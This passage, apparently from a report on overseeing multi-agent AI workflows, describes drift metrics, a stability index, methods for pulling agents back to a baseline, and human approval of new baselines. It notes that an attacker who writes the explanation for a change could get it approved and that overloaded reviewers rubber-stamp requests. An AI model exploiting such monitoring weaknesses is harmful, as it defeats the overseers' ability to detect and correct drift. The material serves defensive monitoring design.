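### Pulling agents back to the baseline

Another approach is to stop the agents drifting, so that the baseline needs less updating. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measurements, including the number of messages needed to hand over a task, how often agents agree and how often people have to intervene. The baseline is a workflow's first 20 interactions. The monitor reports drift when the index, which runs from 0 to 1, stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

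Rath then considers three ways to restore stability. One compresses an agent's history so that old details don't accumulate. Another sends work to the more stable agents and resets the others. The third adds examples from the baseline period to an agent's prompt, using more examples the further the agent has drifted. In the simulations, the third method alone reduced drift by 70 per cent. All three together reduced it by 82 per cent but used 23 per cent more computing.

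All of Rath's figures come from simulated workflows. They depend on how the simulation makes agents drift, so they can't show how common drift is in working systems. Some of the results are also partly circular. Rath reports that drifting systems need three times as many human interventions, but the intervention rate is one of the 12 measurements that define drift.

Twenty interactions are a small sample for a baseline, as the rare but legitimate steps in the supplier enquiries showed. Pulling agents back towards their early behaviour would also undo useful learning. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, the agents that kept to their first answers were the ones that became wrong. The method is better suited to a workflow that is meant to stay the same, such as confirming new bank accounts, than to agents that must keep up with changing facts.

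### Human approval

Somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate, and the traffic alone may not be enough to tell. In a military example from Richard and colleagues, a planning system may reorder its priorities because it has received new intelligence or because it has misunderstood the commander, and the output looks the same in both cases. A person who approves a new baseline therefore needs evidence from outside the agents' messages, such as a record of who requested the change and why.

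It helps to write down the expected effect before making the change. Richard and colleagues mention plans that authorise a limited range of modifications in advance. In its plan for the tax-code agent, the invoice company might state that requests per session should rise from 4.0 to between 4.6 and 5.0, and that a new pair of agents will start exchanging messages. If the average settles at 4.8, the monitor can adopt the new baseline without further review. If it reaches 5.5, something else has changed too, and a person should investigate.

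Requiring approval for new baselines only helps if the manager reviews each request carefully. A manager who receives 40 requests a week will soon accept them all, and an attacker who could write the explanation for a change could get it approved. The company can reduce the number of requests by asking for approval only when the moving baseline has left the approved range. It can guard against false explanations by taking the reasons for changes from its own change records instead of from the agents.

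The approval should also cover only the changes in behaviour that the new workflow explains. A new tax check, for example, justifies more requests per session and contact between one more pair of agents, but the company should leave its baseline for payments to new accounts unchanged.
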